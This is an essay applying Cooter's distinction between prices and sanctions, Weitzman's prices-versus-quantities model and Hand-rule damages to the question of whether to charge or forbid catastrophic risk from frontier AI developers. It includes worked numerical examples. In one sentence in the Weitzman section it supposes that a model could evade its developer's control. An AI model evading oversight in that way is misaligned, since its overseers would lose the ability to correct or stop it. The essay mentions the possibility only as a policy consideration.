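# Prices and sanctions for harms that cannot be compensated, and their use in AI law

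## The difference between a price and a sanction

When an activity endangers other people, the law can charge for it or forbid it. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some argue that the law should forbid them from creating catastrophic risk, on pain of prison or another nonmonetary punishment, because no developer could ever pay for the harm.

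Robert Cooter, a law professor who uses economics to predict how people respond to legal rules, distinguished prices from sanctions in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is a payment the law requires for doing something it permits, and a sanction is a penalty the law imposes for doing something it forbids. A congestion charge is a price, since a driver who pays it may enter the city centre as often as she likes. The penalty for burglary is a sanction, since serving a sentence for one burglary doesn't give anyone the right to commit another.

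*Regulation* magazine summarized Cooter's article in 1985 in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a column of reading notes named after its first item. According to this summary, Cooter disagreed with both legal theorists and economists. Legal theorists described law as commands backed by threats, so they could not explain well why officials cannot run an economy efficiently by giving orders. Economists described law as a schedule of official prices and missed the point that "not all misbehavior ought to be available for purchase".

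Damages are the money a court orders an injurer to pay the victim. Under strict liability, an injurer owes damages for any harm the activity causes, however careful he was. American courts apply this rule mainly to unusually dangerous work, such as the use of explosives. Under negligence, an injurer owes damages only for harm caused by unreasonable conduct. Harvard University's *Legal Theory* describes strict liability and negligence as the two most prominent standards. Recklessness is more serious than negligence because a reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway.

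Cooter classifies strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction. Under strict liability, a quarry owner may blast as much as he likes if he pays for the windows he breaks. Under negligence, a court decides how much care he should take, and he pays only if he took less.

### A smooth cost and a sudden one

A company's costs vary with its precautions differently under a price than under a sanction, and most of Cooter's conclusions follow from that difference. Suppose a company spends *x* dollars on precautions. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *H*. Under strict liability, the company's total expected cost is *x + p(x)H*, which changes continuously with *x*. The company keeps spending until one more dollar of precaution reduces expected damages by only a dollar, so if courts raise damages, it spends more on precautions.

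Now suppose a rule requires precautions worth *x\**, and anyone who spends less is certain to pay a penalty *F*. A company that spends *x* has a total cost of *x + F* if *x* is below *x\** and just *x* otherwise, so its cost drops by *F* at *x\**. Spending more than *x\** saves it nothing further in penalties, and if it spends only part of *x\**, it still pays the full penalty on top. The company therefore chooses between spending *x\** and spending nothing, and it complies whenever *x\** is less than *F*. Once *F* exceeds *x\**, raising it further does not change what the company spends.

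Suppose a fuel depot can fit up to four safety devices, each of which prevents one leak a year. The first device costs $10 a year, the second $15, the third $20 and the fourth $60. The depot's owner cares only about money, and the authorities detect every leak.

| What the law does | Amount | Devices the depot fits |
|---|---|---|
| Requires one device, with a penalty for having fewer | $50 | 1 |
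| Requires one device, with a penalty for having fewer | $100 | 1 |
| Requires two devices, with a penalty for having fewer | $50 | 2 |
| Requires three devices, with a penalty for having fewer | $50 | 3 |
| Charges for each leak | $12 | 1 |
| Charges for each leak | $18 | 2 |
| Charges for each leak | $30 | 3 |

If a rule requires the $10 device, penalties of $11, $50 and $100 all have the same result. The owner's conduct changes when the rule changes. If it requires two devices, he spends $25 to avoid a $50 penalty, and if it requires three, he spends $45. A charge for each leak sets no required number of devices, so the owner fits each one that costs less than the charge it saves him. The number he fits therefore depends on the size of the charge, and a lawmaker who misjudges the charge by a few dollars can get a different number.

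If the rule in the example required all four devices, compliance would cost $105, and the owner would rather pay either penalty than fit any devices. A sanction lower than the cost of compliance works as a flat fee for ignoring the rule.

Cooter claims that real sanctions are seldom too small. According to the Cato Institute summary, he holds that the typical sanction is more than enough to deter most people, so a moderate change in its size or frequency would change few people's decisions. A moderate change in a price would affect many people, because each is weighing a bit more of the activity against a bit more money. A lawmaker setting a sanction therefore has to draw the line between permitted and forbidden conduct in the right place, while one setting a price has to measure the harm correctly. Cooter's rule for choosing between them depends on which of those is easier to find out.

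Errors in the amount therefore matter most for a price. The lecture notes in the University of Wisconsin's *Tort Law 2* distinguish two kinds of error in court awards of damages. Random errors have no effect, because injurers respond to the average award, which is still right. Damages consistently set below the actual harm lead to too little precaution, and damages consistently set above it lead to too much.

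### When the penalty is uncertain

The depot's owner faced a certain penalty, which few real offenders do. Somebody who calculates considers the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of suffering it. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, a $50 penalty has an expected value of $5, and the owner saves money by leaving out the $10 device. At $100 he has no reason to prefer either course, and at $150 he complies. Raising the penalty from $50 to $150 therefore changes his decision, and the sanction has started to behave like a price.

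A chapter of *Law and Economics*, the textbook Cooter himself wrote with Ulen, states that "to economists, sanctions look like prices". Its example is embezzlement and similar white-collar crime, which people tend to commit after weighing the likely gain against the risk of punishment. If the chance of a fine falls by 5 percent and the fine rises by 5 percent, the expected fine stays roughly the same, and so, presumably, does the amount of crime. Since catching embezzlers is expensive and collecting fines is cheap, the chapter reaches the conclusion that the economist Gary Becker made famous, that the authorities should spend little on detection and severely fine the few offenders they catch.

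These two positions are compatible only because they describe people in different situations. The textbook's embezzler is near the margin. Most of the people in the 1984 article are not, because the penalty they face is well above what they would gain. Living Economics, a teaching site that summarises the article, concedes that some people discount a sanction by the chance of being caught and treat it as a price. But it argues that most people will obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so choosing the right standard perhaps matters more than setting the level of the penalty.

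That answer is plausible for motorists but less obviously right for a company that expects very large profits from a risky step. A fine far larger than needed to deter any motorist may still be smaller than the company's gain, and the company then decides as the depot's owner did when the rule required four devices.

### Telling one from the other

A fine can be either a price or a sanction. Parking in a prohibited spot and driving drunk are both illegal, and both lead to fines. Yet most people regard the parking fine as the cost of a convenience and the drunk-driving fine as punishment for something nobody should do.

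Cooter distinguishes a price from a sanction by what makes the amount increase. A price normally varies with the harm and not with the payer's state of mind, because its purpose is to make the payer bear the cost of the activity. A sanction normally rises with intent or malice and need not vary with the harm. Repetition, like intent, normally raises a sanction but not a price. Living Economics notes that extra penalties for repeated parking violations are rare, and infers that most judges treat parking fines as prices, which leaves each motorist free to decide how often the convenience is worth the money. By contrast, judges readily raise the penalty for a second drunk-driving offence.

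Another way to tell a price from a sanction is to ask whether paying entitles a person to continue. A coin in a parking meter buys an hour of parking, and another coin buys another hour, but a drunk driver who pays the fine on the spot still may not drive home. A parking ticket is harder to classify. Formally, the motorist has done something forbidden and has bought no right to do it again. But if the only consequence of doing it again is another ticket for the same amount, the lack of a right makes little difference to anyone deciding where to park.

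Punitive damages are called damages, and a plaintiff collects them in a civil court, but they are a sanction because they depend on the defendant's state of mind. In most American states, Cooter (1999) reports in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, a court may award them only for conduct that is malicious, willful, fraudulent or similarly bad. Cooter also describes courts mislabeling compensation as punishment. Courts have no method for calculating what would compensate a man for the indignity of being punched in the nose while peacefully drinking a beer, and they have sometimes added "punitive" damages to make up the shortfall. That money compensates the victim, and Cooter thinks courts should say so.

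The same paper explains why the size of a payment is also a poor guide to whether it is a price or a sanction. Damages that work as a price are set to restore the victim's loss, while damages that work as a sanction must exceed the injurer's gain, so that the injurer would have done better to obey. Suppose a firm saves $1 million by skipping a safety test and does $300,000 of harm. Full compensation leaves the firm $700,000 ahead, so a court that wants to stop the practice must order it to pay more than $1 million. If the firm had saved only $100,000, an award of $300,000 would both compensate the victim and deter the firm, and nobody could tell from the amount alone whether it was a price or a sanction.

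These tests do not all classify negligence the same way. A negligent driver usually owes the cost of the harm, as a strictly liable one would, and owes no less if the lapse was innocent. By the test of what raises the amount, negligence looks like a price. It counts as a sanction because of the legal line, since a driver who meets the standard of care owes nothing and one who narrowly misses it owes the whole loss. For a lawmaker, the line is the better guide here because it is what the driver responds to.

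### People who do not calculate

The cost curves distinguish a sanction from a price by its shape, but both describe people who weigh what an act will cost them. The legal scholar Dale Nance objects that a sanction is not just a high price, because the law also guides people who never calculate. Many drivers avoid driving drunk because the law forbids it. They don't know what the penalty is, and doubling it would not change their behavior.

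In *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, Migotti (2024) grants that certain penalties can easily be made to look just like prices. But he denies that penalties and prices are equivalent in practice merely because both attach costs to actions.

Later work by Cooter, an economist, gives the objection some support. In *Expressive Law and Economics*, Cooter (1998) distinguishes people who see a sanction as an external constraint, as they would a price, from people who hold the obligation as a value and will give something up to honour it. He then asks what a law can do if nobody enforces it. In one of his models, everybody breaks a norm, and anyone who kept it alone would be worse off, although all would gain if all kept it. Once more than three quarters of people comply, complying becomes the better choice for the rest. If that many people switch out of respect for the law, the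 rest will comply too, without any penalty.

In *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law*, Cooter (2000) reports that smoking almost disappeared from American airports after signs went up prohibiting it, although officials apparently never enforced the ban. He also reports that pavements in Berkeley became much cleaner after the town council required owners to clean up after their dogs, although officials never issued a citation.

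These cases show that a prohibition can work without an official penalty, which is a weaker point than Nance's. Cooter explains that the new rules emboldened ordinary people to complain, and that smokers and dog owners anticipated the complaints. Someone who puts out a cigarette to avoid a rude remark is still weighing consequences. Income tax, another of Cooter's examples, supports Nance's point better. In some countries most citizens pay although the probability of prosecution for evasion is extremely low, so the expected penalty cannot explain much of their compliance. Cooter attributes it to internalized norms, and says that Americans and Swiss pay scrupulously while Belgians and French do so less. Respect for a rule evidently varies from place to place, so a lawmaker cannot assume it.

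The objection gives a reason to forbid catastrophic AI risk whether or not anyone could pay for the harm. A company may weigh costs against benefits, but some of its engineers and executives would refuse to work on a project that the law forbids, while going along with one that merely exposes their employer to a large bill. The objection also weakens the case for severe punishment, because people who obey a prohibition out of respect for the law would obey it without the threat of prison.

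## When to charge for an activity and when to forbid it

A lawmaker choosing between a price and a sanction needs to know what officials can find out about the activity, whether the people it endangers could sell their consent to it, and how sharply the harm increases as the activity grows. Economists and lawyers have written at length on all three questions, mostly with pollution and theft in mind.

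### What officials know

According to the Cato Institute summary, Cooter's rule is that officials should use a sanction if they "know the optimal level of behavior in general" but cannot measure the harm in particular cases. They should use a price if they can measure the harm in particular cases but do not know the best level of behavior.

A speed limit outside a school is a good use of a sanction, because the council knows that about 20 miles an hour is right but could never work out how much danger each passing car adds. Prices work well for rubbish collection. The council can weigh each load and knows what disposal costs, but it doesn't know how much rubbish a particular restaurant ought to produce, so it charges by weight and lets the restaurant decide.

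Living Economics explains the rule in terms of who knows the costs and benefits of an activity. Where ordinary people could easily be either victims or injurers, as on the roads, they judge both well, and there is usually a community standard that the law can enforce. A price works better when officials know the costs best and private people know the benefits best, particularly if the cost of complying varies widely between people.

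Frontier AI is a hard case for this rule because officials know neither how much harm to expect nor what conduct to require. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind people fear, so officials cannot use past accidents to estimate how likely one is or how much harm it would do. People disagree about which tests a model should pass before release, and some think that nobody should train more capable models at all. The law cannot rely on a community standard either, because hardly anyone outside a few companies has ever been in a position to cause the harm.

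The summary also states the rule in terms of the cost of information. Under this version, officials should impose a sanction if accurate information about efficient behavior is cheaper to obtain than accurate information about the harm, and a price if the reverse is true. The earlier wording gives no answer when officials know neither the efficient behavior nor the harm, but this one nearly always does, because one kind of information will usually be cheaper to obtain.

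For some precautions, it is clearly easier to learn the right conduct than the size of the harm. Suppose that securing a dangerous model against theft costs $10 million, and that a catastrophe would cost at least $1 trillion. The precaution is worth taking if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 100,000. An official who is confident that it does can require it without knowing whether the true harm is $1 trillion or $50 trillion, whereas an official setting a price would need the figure. This advantage disappears when the decision is whether to train a more capable model at all, because the right answer depends on how great the danger is, and officials must estimate the harm to find it. Cooter's rule therefore supports compulsory precautions better than it supports a general ban.

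European lawmakers have instead sorted AI systems by risk, an approach that Roee Sarel, a scholar of law and economics, criticizes in *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023). Sarel concluded that a proposed European directive on AI liability might in effect impose strict liability on high-risk systems and a fault-based rule, similar to negligence, on the rest. In Cooter's terms, the directive would have put a price on the riskier systems and a sanction on the others. Sarel objects that the line between high and lower risk does not necessarily match the reasons for preferring one kind of liability to the other. The European Commission has since withdrawn the directive.

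### Whether anyone could buy consent

Another reason to forbid conduct is that it takes something the owner was entitled to refuse to sell. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) set out the idea in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, which lawyers still use to classify legal rights. In their example, Taney owns a cabbage patch and Marshall wants a cabbage. If a property rule protects the patch, Marshall must buy the cabbage at a price Taney accepts, and Taney may refuse. If a liability rule protects it, Marshall may take the cabbage and pay whatever value the state sets, even if Taney would have demanded more. Under an inalienability rule, Taney may not sell at all, as when the law refuses to enforce a sale he made while drunk.

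If a thief had only to pay the market value of what he took, Marshall could take Taney's $2 cabbage for $2 whenever he liked, and Taney would lose his right to refuse. Any thief could turn any property rule into a liability rule. Calabresi and Melamed therefore argue that a thief must face something more than the value of the goods, to protect the distinction between buying and taking. Their argument holds even if every thief is caught, because a thief who paid full value would still have taken away the owner's power to refuse.

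Richard Posner, a judge and a leading figure in the economic study of law, reached a similar result by considering the costs of bargaining. In *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, Posner (1985) argues that the main function of criminal law in a capitalist society is to stop people from bypassing the market where bargaining is easy. Someone who wants a neighbor's car can easily make an offer, and the neighbor knows better than any court what the car is worth to her. If the person who wants the car cannot afford her price, taking it moves it to someone who values it less, because economists measure value by willingness to pay. If the law let people take cars, thieves would spend money on taking them and owners on guarding them, and this spending would produce nothing.

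Posner limits the argument to transfers that are not part of some productive act. An inventor whose product ruins the makers of an older one also takes income from people who never agreed to lose it. But the law does not treat the inventor as a thief, because invention creates wealth as well as moving it, and the inventor could not identify all the losers and negotiate with them.

A frontier developer resembles the inventor more than the thief. It is making something useful, and it could not bargain with eight billion people over a small risk to each. Even if it tried, anyone could hold out for a larger payment. Such difficulties are a standard reason for using a liability rule for road accidents. Drivers cannot ask permission from every stranger they endanger, so the law lets them drive and makes them pay for the damage they are liable for. Both theories therefore seem to favor a price for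 a risk that falls on everyone.

Two considerations weaken that result. First, a liability rule works only if the state can set a value for the harm, and a court may have no way to value a life. Second, although a developer cannot bargain with each member of the public, it can bargain with a legislature that represents them. Suppose the legislature permits training only if developers keep a model's capabilities below a certain limit. A developer that breaks the limit has bypassed a negotiation that was open to it, much as Posner's car thief did. If it could break the limit and simply pay the assessed damage, it could turn any limit into a charge at will, as Marshall did with the cabbages. This is a good reason to punish a developer for breaking a limit that the legislature has already set, but it does not help the legislature decide whether to set one.

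### How steeply the harm rises

The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) provided the standard way of deciding whether a regulator should set a limit or a charge. It considers a regulator who must issue one simple instruction before knowing exactly what compliance will cost. The regulator can order a certain amount of some good, such as clean air, or name a price for it and let firms choose the amount. With complete knowledge, both produce the same result. Without it, a limit fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain, while a charge fixes the cost of the last unit but leaves the amount uncertain.

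Let *q* be the amount of the good, *B(q)* its benefit to society and *C(q)* the cost of producing it. The comparative advantage of prices over quantities, *Δ*, is the expected net benefit with a price minus the expected net benefit with a limit:

*Δ ≈ σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)*

Here *σ²* is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. *C″* is the rate at which marginal cost rises with *q*, and it is positive. *B″* is the rate at which marginal benefit, the benefit of one more unit, changes with *q*, and it is negative because each further unit does less good. The limit is better when *Δ* is negative, which happens exactly when marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises.

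Suppose a factory discharges a pollutant into a river. The regulator expects removing the 100th kilogram each day to cost $100 and do $100 of good. It can order the factory to remove 100 kilograms, or it can charge $100 for each kilogram left in the water. Each further kilogram removed costs $1 more than the last, so *C″* is 1, and does $4 less good, so *B″* is −4. The regulator's estimate of marginal cost is wrong by $10, and the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower, so *σ²* is 100.

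With the charge, the factory removes pollutant until removing another kilogram would cost more than $100. If removal costs more than expected, the factory stops at 90 kilograms, and if it costs less, the factory continues to 110.

| Actual marginal cost | Removed under the charge | Benefit, compared with the limit | Cost, compared with the limit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 above the estimate | 90 kg | $1,200 less | $1,050 less | $150 worse |
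| $10 below the estimate | 110 kg | $800 more | $950 more | $150 worse |

The formula gives the same answer: −200 + 50 = −150. The limit is better by $150 a day because a shortfall does more harm to the river than it saves the factory. If each further kilogram did only 50 cents less good than the last, *Δ* would be −25 + 50 = 25, and the charge would be better by $25 a day.

Weitzman gives examples in which the benefit changes abruptly, such as the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, or an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. A government that sets a price for rescue flights may get too few, which would be a disaster, or more than it can use. Weitzman also observes that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than limits can. The loss from using a price grows without bound as the benefit curve bends more sharply or the marginal cost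 curve flattens, while prices have a very large advantage only in the unusual case where both curves are nearly flat.

The argument for limiting frontier AI rather than charging for it is that harm might rise slowly as models become more capable, then very steeply once a model can evade its developer's control or help a novice make a pathogen. If so, a charge set slightly too low could be disastrous. Weitzman's article gives another reason to favor a limit. Prices have an advantage when many independent producers have different costs, because a price leads the producers who can reduce harm most cheaply to make most of the reductions. That advantage is smaller when a few producers use similar technology, as in frontier AI.

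But nobody knows where the steep part begins, which weakens the case for a limit. Suppose a catastrophe costing $1 trillion happens as soon as capability passes some threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. Each step up the scale then adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, or $10 billion of expected harm, whether at 5 or at 95. Expected harm therefore rises in a straight line even though actual harm jumps at the threshold, so *B″* is zero and a charge is better. A lawmaker needs at least a rough idea of where the danger starts to use steepness as an argument for a limit.

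Uncertainty about the size of the harm does not by itself favor a limit either. It does not appear in the formula because it affects a charge and a limit equally. Weitzman identifies an exception, which may be his model's best argument for a limit on frontier AI. If precautions tend to be most expensive when they are most valuable, a charge leads firms to cut back on them at those times. That pattern is plausible for AI, because a breakthrough that makes a new model far more profitable raises the cost of delaying it and may also make the delay more valuable.

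Countries may also choose differently from the world as a whole. Weitzman's *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019) extends the model to pollution that crosses borders. If the uncertainties in different jurisdictions are independent, each does best by comparing the slopes of its own marginal benefit and marginal cost. A country that would suffer only a tenth of the harm from an AI catastrophe has a marginal benefit curve a tenth as steep as the world's, so it might prefer a charge where a world government would prefer a limit.

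A quantity limit is very different from a criminal ban. Weitzman assumes that firms obey the limit, and his model does not include punishment or blame. Governments often enforce pollution limits by issuing tradeable permits, so one company may emit more if another emits less. A ban sets the permitted amount at zero, which is right only if even the smallest amount does more harm than good. Someone could accept the argument for limiting AI capability and still prefer tradeable permits to a criminal ban.

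### What a charge does to a rule

These comparisons assume that a charge changes only what conduct costs. An experiment suggests that it can also change how people see the conduct. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. When parents came after closing time, a teacher had to stay with the child. For the first four weeks, they only counted late arrivals. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for parents who came more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not.

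In the centres with the fine, lateness rose over the next few weeks and settled at almost twice its original level. Those centres dropped the fine in week 17 without explanation, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher until the fine turned the teacher's extra time into a service they could buy. Or parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and may have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would follow. The second explanation doesn't require a change in anyone's values, and it suggests that a low charge can deter less than a vague threat.

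The study tested one small fine in one city, so it does not show that a large fine would have failed. Later evidence is mixed. Holmås, Kjerstad, Lurås and colleagues (2010), in *Does Monetary Punishment Crowd Out Pro-Social Motivation?*, studied Norwegian local governments, some of which faced fines if patients stayed in hospital because no care place was ready. Patients stayed longer where the fines applied. By contrast, Haselhuhn, Pope, Schweitzer and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior*, found that customers of a video-rental chain were more punctual after paying a late fee. Larger fees had more effect, though the effect faded quickly. These customers were already paying to keep a film for a set time, so they probably had less goodwill to lose.

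*The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* argues similarly that, for companies, taxing hazards instead of forbidding them weakens the moral force of the law. A board of directors may feel no guilt about an activity it can pay for, but it may have felt none before the charge either. The effect could be greater on engineers who would have respected a prohibition. The day-care results also suggest caution about charging for a dangerous activity now and forbidding it later, since parents did not return to their old behavior when the fine ended. But the centres never tried replacing the fine with a prohibition, so the study does not show what would happen if a government did.

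### The case for charging

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, both at Harvard Law School, argue that economists have accepted the case for limits too readily. In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002), they point out that Weitzman's result depends on a single fixed rate of charge. A government could instead publish a schedule in which the rate rises with the harm, as income tax rates rise with income.

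In the river example, the regulator could charge $100 for failing to remove the 100th kilogram, $104 for the 99th, $108 for the 98th and so on, matching the harm each kilogram does. If the factory's costs are $10 higher than expected, it removes 98 kilograms, compared with 90 under the flat charge. If they are $10 lower, it removes 102, compared with 110. In both cases society is $10 a day better off than with the limit and $160 better off than with the flat charge. The regulator does not need to know the factory's costs, because the factory knows them and acts on them.

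Kaplow and Shavell then extend the argument to harm that officials cannot predict. The government sets the charge equal to the expected harm at each level of the activity. The firm then minimizes the sum of its spending on precautions and the expected harm, as it would under strict liability. A well-meaning official who knew the firm's costs would minimize the same sum. Kaplow and Shavell treat a limit as an extreme tax, zero up to the limit and prohibitive beyond it, and see no reason to think that such a tax resembles the expected harm. They reject the common belief that limits protect better against the risk of a very large harm. They also doubt that limits are better in emergencies, since officials can announce a higher charge as quickly as a lower limit.

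Charging AI developers instead of banning their models would let useful work continue. A developer knows much more than officials do about what a delay would cost, which safety measures are cheap, and what its customers would lose if it withdrew a model. A ban on models above a certain capability would stop one that was about to speed up the search for new drugs along with one that wrote slightly better advertisements. With a charge, the developer of the first might pay and proceed, and the developer of the second might give up. When nobody is certain whether a benefit is worth its cost, Calabresi and Melamed similarly advise putting the cost on whoever is best placed to compare the two.

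This argument assumes that officials can estimate the expected harm and observe how much of the dangerous activity each firm carries out. *The Limits of Economism* argues that no one could in practice calculate the best tax on a corporate hazard. Companies could also easily evade such taxes, it adds, so the government would only be replacing technical inspectors with tax investigators. Weitzman himself gives the example of mines that pollute nearby water, where measuring what seeps into the ground is difficult or impossible but checking that a mine has installed the required equipment is fairly simple. It would likewise be far easier for auditors to check whether a developer ran a required test than to measure how much risk its model adds.

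Kaplow and Shavell reply, with good reason, that setting the best limit requires the same estimate of expected harm as setting a charge, along with some idea of what compliance will cost. Their reply does not address the difficulty of observing the risk, which is the more serious problem for frontier AI because there is no agreed unit for measuring catastrophic risk. A charge also works only if the developer can pay it.

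A lawmaker can use both charges and prohibitions. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that a charge combined with a minimum and a maximum quantity must do better than either a charge or a limit alone, because each is a special case of the combination. Applied to AI, this would mean charging for the ordinary harm that models do, such as a wrong diagnosis, and forbidding only the steps whose expected harm is too large or too poorly understood to charge for. A hospital could still use a model to read scans, and somebody would pay for its mistakes, even if the law forbade some steps in training much more dangerous models.

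## Setting money awards for harms that money cannot repair

If a hospital's AI model misreads a scan and the patient dies, someone may have to pay damages, but money won't bring the patient back. People who want to forbid catastrophic AI risk often argue that money cannot make up for mass deaths, so the law needs something other than money to prevent them. This argument conflates two problems that have different remedies.

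A harm is incompensable if no sum of money can make up for it to the victim, and unpayable if the damages exceed everything the liable party owns. A child's death is incompensable, yet a car maker can easily pay a $5 million court award for it. If an AI system destroyed $20 trillion of property, the owners could in principle replace what they lost, but no company has $20 trillion to pay them. Human extinction would be both incompensable and unpayable, and no one would be left to receive damages.

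In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), law professor Gabriel Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable" because nobody could bring a lawsuit or collect the award. He includes extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from working, and harms whose awards would be too large for any insurer to cover. He says current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. The category is useful for deciding when an ordinary lawsuit fails, but it combines losses that are too large to pay with losses that money cannot repair. A richer company or a larger insurance policy could make an unpayable property loss payable, but neither would make a death compensable. Whether money can help prevent deaths that it cannot compensate for is a separate question.

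### Why the law does not permit everything

In his paper on punitive damages, Cooter defines perfect compensation as a sum that leaves the victim indifferent between being injured and receiving the money, and not being injured at all. If courts could always award that sum, victims would have no reason to mind being injured. The law could then permit any harmful act and make injurers pay for the harm.

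Cooter rejects this mainly because perfect compensation is sometimes impossible. A court can look up the price of a wrecked car, but a destroyed painting is harder to value because nothing else is quite like it. A parent whose child has died may find the question of compensation meaningless, because no sum could leave her indifferent between the money and the child. Courts still award "compensatory damages" in such cases, and Cooter thinks the name is badly misleading, since the real purpose is to deter others from taking unreasonable risks.

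He contrasts two ways the law can treat a harmful act. A liability right is a price, because it permits the act as long as the injurer pays for the harm, while a prohibition is a sanction.

| | Liability right | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| The injurer's act | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The law's goal | Make the injurer bear the cost of the harm | Deter the act |
| Damages that achieve it | Enough to compensate the victim perfectly | More than the injurer gained |

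The difference matters when somebody dies, because a court can often measure the injurer's gain even if the victim's loss has no money equivalent. Cooter adds that both kinds of damages achieve their goals only if courts make no errors and injurers are rational, informed and solvent.

### Working backwards from a precaution

Someone who skips a precaution saves its cost. Usually no accident follows and they keep the savings, so the award after an accident has to be much larger than the savings to deter them. Cooter calculates how much larger by reversing a negligence test that the American judge Learned Hand stated in 1947.

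Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the liability it would be expected to avoid. If the precaution reduces the probability of an accident by *p*, and the liability for an accident is *L*, then skipping it is negligent when *B* is less than *pL*. Hand used the test where no community standard existed, taking *p* and *L* as known to find out how much care the law should require. Cooter considers the opposite case, in which people agree about the precaution but cannot put a figure on the loss. A company that skips the precaution saves *B* and adds *pL* to its expected liability. It therefore has no reason to skip it once *pL* is at least *B*, and the smallest award that achieves this is

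*L = B / p*

Suppose social norms require people to spend $100 on a precaution that reduces the probability of a child's accidental death by 0.0001. The award for the death is then $100 / 0.0001, or $1 million. A company facing that award will spend up to $100 to reduce the probability of such a death by 0.0001. Cooter calls this the risk-equivalent method because it equates money with risk, not with the child's life.

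Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, explains why a risk can have a price when the loss does not. He imagines a worker who might breathe in a chemical that raises his chance of dying of lung cancer in 20 years from 1 percent to 2 percent. The worker would pay $15,000 to avoid the exposure, or accept $15,000 to undergo it, but he cannot imagine any sum he would accept for certain death. If he is a reasonable person, the award for his death should be $15,000 divided by the 0.01 increase in risk, or $1.5 million. People often make such choices, for example when they decide how much to spend on a safer car.

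If Cooter is right, courts probably award too little for deaths. He reports that in a 1996 survey of American state courts, the median award in 28 motor-vehicle cases with a wrongful-death claim was about $927,000. Experts advising the Environmental Protection Agency had recommended a value of $5.9 million per life in 1997 dollars, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. Cooter warns that the sample is small and the data are poor, but he doubts that better data would close so large a gap.

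### Applying the method to AI

Suppose a government requires frontier developers to spend $1 billion on a precaution, such as extra months of testing before a release. The award needed to make a developer comply depends on how much the precaution reduces the risk of catastrophe.

| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe | *p* | Award, *B / p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.001 | $1 trillion |
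| 0.001 percentage points | 0.00001 | $100 trillion |

A court could therefore set an award for an incompensable catastrophe without deciding what the lives were worth. But for a given cost, the less a precaution reduces risk, the higher the award, because a government that requires $1 billion of spending for a tiny reduction in risk implicitly places an enormous value on avoiding the catastrophe. If the government was wrong to require the precaution, the award will be wrong too. The values implied by real safety rules vary widely. Cooter cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who found that the cost per life saved under American regulations ranged from $100,000 for a rule on space heaters to $72 billion for a 1987 standard on formaldehyde. An award based on the formaldehyde standard would be 720,000 times as large as one based on the space heater rule.

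The figures for *B* and *p* must also describe the last precaution the law requires, not the average of all of them. Suppose the law requires both the precaution in the table's first row and a cheaper one that costs $100 million and reduces the risk by a full percentage point. Together they cost $1.1 billion and reduce the risk by 1.1 points, which gives an award of $100 billion. A developer facing that award would take the cheaper precaution but skip the other, because spending $1 billion would save it only $100 million in expected liability.

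Experts who disagree about *p* by a factor of 100 will disagree about the award by the same factor. As with the fuel depot's penalties, the disagreement matters little under negligence if even the lower award makes developers comply. Under strict liability, an award 100 times too high would push a developer to spend far too much on safety or give up useful work.

The standard of precaution for AI can come from another kind of risk. An award based on one risk gives companies a reason to spend at the same rate to prevent others, and Cooter presents this uniformity as an advantage. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan mentions that American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which amounts to paying $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death. If each of eight billion people would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, a precaution that did so would be worth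 $80 billion. The corresponding award for extinction would be $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output, even without counting people not yet born. A court would still have to estimate how much each AI precaution reduces the risk.

### What the method needs

Supporters of liability for AI often argue that governments can use it without knowing how to make AI safe. Weil calls this its key advantage over regulation, because he does not think anyone yet knows which steps would be enough, and he wants the companies with the expertise to work it out. Risk-equivalent awards lose part of that advantage. A court using strict liability normally doesn't have to decide what precautions were reasonable, but Cooter acknowledges that it must do so to calculate *B / p*. Under his 1984 rule, officials who know the right conduct but cannot measure the harm should impose a sanction. The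 method is therefore most useful for deciding how large a money penalty must be to enforce a precaution that people already agree on, and less useful for deciding whether anyone should train a more capable model.

In *Can We Compensate for Incompensable Harms?*, a direct reply to Cooter, the law professor Ayal also points out a problem for negligence law. If a court uses Hand's formula to find *L*, the size of the loss, it cannot also use it to find how much care the law should require, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns. The court must get the standard of care from somewhere else. For driving or child safety, it can look to what careful people do, but for frontier AI it would probably have to rely on a legislature or regulator.

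Deterrence also depends on how likely injurers are to be held liable. When some injurers escape liability, Cooter would divide the damages by the probability that a court holds them liable. If half of them escape, he would double the damages. He would not increase the damages for an accident like the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which everyone was bound to notice. An AI catastrophe might be just as noticeable, but investigators might not be able to trace it to one developer's model. No court could hold a developer liable after human extinction, so no increase in damages would deter developers from risking it.

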